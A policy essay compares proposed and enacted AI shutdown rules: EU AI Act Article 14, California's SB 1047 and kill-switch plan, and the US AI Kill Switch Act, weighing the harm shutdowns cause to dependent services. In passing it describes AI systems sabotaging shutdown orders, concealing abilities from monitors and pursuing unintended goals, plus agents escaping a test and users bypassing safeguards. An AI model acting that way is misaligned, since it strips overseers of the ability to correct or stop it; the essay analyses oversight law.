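Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, guard against trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

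Article 14 is closer to the broad view than any of the American texts are, because its stop button comes last in a list much like Aguirre's. But it still gives overseers less than the broad view requires, since someone who can reverse each decision to cut off a hospital may be unable to make the system put hospitals first from now on.

Requiring a "safe state" protects people who depend on a machine more than requiring only a switch. If only the software has to be safe, the grid's AI system could comply by closing its files properly while the region lost power. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it makes more sense to count a blackout as unsafe. The provider would then need to design a gentler stop, and the grid company would need someone to take over. A separate article on robustness includes backup plans only as an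 option for providers.

Article 14 might not cover the grid's AI system. The act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, says these components protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A company could argue that Article 14 doesn't apply to its dispatching system because the grid can't run without that system. That would be perverse, and the act's own definition, which a recital can't override, is wider because it includes components whose failure endangers people.

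The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay gives companies time to comply, but dispatchers can also retire in that time. A company that waits for the deadline may need years to rebuild a shift of dispatchers, even if it can install a stop button in a month.

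The UK has no equivalent duty, and an amendment on the subject by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, failed.

### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of very expensive AI models to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them.

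That limit matters because anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run a copy that its developer can't reach. Jackson recalls in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill, including what they called its "technically infeasible requirements". Limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control made it feasible, but also meant that a developer could carry out what the bill defined as a full shutdown while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere.

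SB 1047 also required developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is the most direct reference in any of these texts to the harm a shutdown could cause, and it applied to the people who would have carried out the shutdown. But a developer can take a risk into account and do nothing to reduce it. The developer may not even know about the risk, since a hospital can depend on a model through software bought from another company. A more useful clause required developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would enact a full shutdown. That could have made it harder for them to keep delaying a shutdown because each new harm seemed small.

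Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California State Assembly, rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He was right that the setting matters. A cheap dispatching program can do more harm by stopping than an expensive chatbot can, and a threshold based on training cost will miss that program.

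### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

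Such a company would have to keep the ability to stop its system from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to take these steps after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
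- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The last of these belongs to the broad view. If the overseer of the grid told the AI system to protect hospitals and it cut off their power anyway, the region could be in a loss-of-control scenario even if the switch worked perfectly. (The EU Code of Practice is less clear about this because its "or" is ambiguous.) But the bill's remedy belongs to the narrow view, because the powers it lists are mostly ways to slow, restrict or stop a system, and none of them would make the system put hospitals first.

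The bill says the Secretary must consider a graduated framework when writing the rules. The framework would start with measures such as throttling, which means slowing the system or giving it less computing power. Later steps could be disabling one capability, suspending the system or shutting it down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would give the order and the company would carry it out, with no button in a government building.

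The Secretary must also consider two things that bear directly on C: the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This is a weak duty, because a Secretary could comply by considering both and requiring nothing. An earlier version would be a good fallback for most chatbot users. It would help the grid company less if it shared the fault, and no AI company can supply a region with trained dispatchers.

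Once an incident has happened, the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill doesn't mention the cost of a shutdown. Suppose a fault in the grid's AI system costs the region 50 a day and the shutdown cost C is 80. A shutdown might be proportionate to the fault and still do more harm than it prevents. A sensible official would take the blackout into account, but the bill doesn't require this. The company must tell users about an order as far as is practicable, but only after receiving it, so a hospital could learn of the outage as it began.

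Ignoring an emergency order could lead to a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a fine of $20 million a day would be ruinous. For Anthropic, which took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, that fine would be less than a quarter of revenue. If a company earned most of its money from one model, paying the fine might be cheaper than obeying. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the stronger threat.

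### Would it have covered the incidents behind it?

Congressman Ted Lieu's office argued in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind two recent events, the breach of Hugging Face and the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

It is doubtful that Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model it hadn't released. A lawyer might answer that it was no longer a test once the agents had escaped, but the bill would still apply only to systems offered to others.

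In June, the worry was that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so it had no revenue from the previous calendar year and wouldn't meet the revenue test if that test applies to each model separately. The Secretary could fix the revenue problem through the bill's yearly updates to the definitions of the companies and systems it covers, but the bill doesn't provide for updates to the definition of an incident.

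The sponsors' broader argument, that the government needs "clear authority and process," is better. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. In practice the export controls cut off everyone. Under a law written for this purpose, officials might have asked for something narrower, such as blocking the requests that caused the concern. A clear legal power can therefore lower C by letting officials choose a smaller shutdown, if the company has built a way to carry it out.

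As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to start again in the next one.

### Companies or governments?

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused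 because another study could mean more delay. The bill can still go through the ordinary process.

Paul was worried about the burden of building switches rather than the consequences of using them, but his example is still a good one. If a pharmacy relies on software to catch dangerous combinations of drugs, switching the software off could kill patients, and a law that treats it like a chatbot would not account for this risk.

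An advantage of Kennedy's approach is that the company usually knows its system best and can act within minutes. But the company loses income when it stops the system, so it may wait too long. Officials may act too readily because they lose little by stopping it.

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed an executive order telling officials to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory AI kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order itself did not require a switch. The resulting recommendations would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down. State officials could also order a shutdown when a company refuses to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

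The California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They could act before anything has gone wrong, whereas the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to find that an incident had already occurred. The California officials would also have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The AI Kill Switch Act has no rule about when an order ends, so people who depend on the system could be without it for much longer.

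The recommendations have no legal force. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to pursue legislation after taking office in January.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The developer would bear most of the cost of such a pause.

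### The case against a mandate

President Trump has rejected AI regulation in general. WLRN quotes a post of 14 September in which he suggested that the regulation AI executives were asking for would, if strong, drive their companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". These statements and his remark that people will always have something to stop the machines suggest that he considers a law requiring an off switch unnecessary. But if a switch will always exist, such a law should cost companies very little, so the remark is a poor reason to oppose it. The risk of bankruptcy would be a better objection to frequent shutdowns than to having a switch.

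Business customers have a more practical worry. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the AI Kill Switch Act raises concerns about keeping firms running. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, objects that the proposed triggers depend on judgement, and calls a shutdown order "a paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on dependent systems. That phrase understates the problem, because such an order could succeed in stopping the system and still do a great deal of harm.

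A government could also misuse the power, for example by threatening a company that had criticised it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but only from the same Secretary who gave the order. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, and the Secretary has to report to Congress on every order. These safeguards protect against a long abuse of the power but only weakly against a short one, since a company could lose a week's income before a judge looked at the case. Letting a court suspend the order quickly, as California's plan would, gives better protection, but a judge might allow a dangerous system to restart.

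The bill could also make shutdowns more harmful by encouraging the use of AI where more is at stake. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, says in the announcement from Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and expects developers with good shutdown controls to deploy AI in "higher-stakes markets". He sees this as a benefit, and he may be right, but a shutdown does the most harm in those markets. If a hospital dismisses staff because the law guarantees that someone can stop its AI system, the guarantee will have made stopping the system more harmful.

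### Why require a switch that isn't enough?

A legislator who votes for a switch doesn't necessarily hold the narrow view. A law that requires brakes doesn't imply that brakes are all a driver needs. Someone who thinks that control means directing outcomes can still want a way to stop a machine when attempts to direct it fail.

An off switch is also easier to agree on. To require that AI systems produce good outcomes, legislators would have to say which outcomes are good. Most would put hospitals before factories, but they would soon disagree about what a chatbot should tell teenagers or whether software should replace clerks. Lieu and Moran, who belong to different parties, needn't settle these questions to agree that a company should be able to stop its own model, and an inspector can check whether the company is able to do so.

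There is also good reason to act early, because shutting down a model, or practising a shutdown, causes little disruption while few essential services rely on it. A law passed after a region has lost its dispatchers can still force the company to install a switch, but the officials who control it will be as reluctant to use it as the overseer was.

The same reasoning applies to fallbacks, which most of these texts neglect, though legislators already require them in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to plan how to leave any outside technology supplier that supports a critical function. They must test these plans and be able to leave without disrupting their business. A similar rule for the grid company would have required it to show, before the last dispatchers left, that it could disconnect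 the AI system and keep supplying power.
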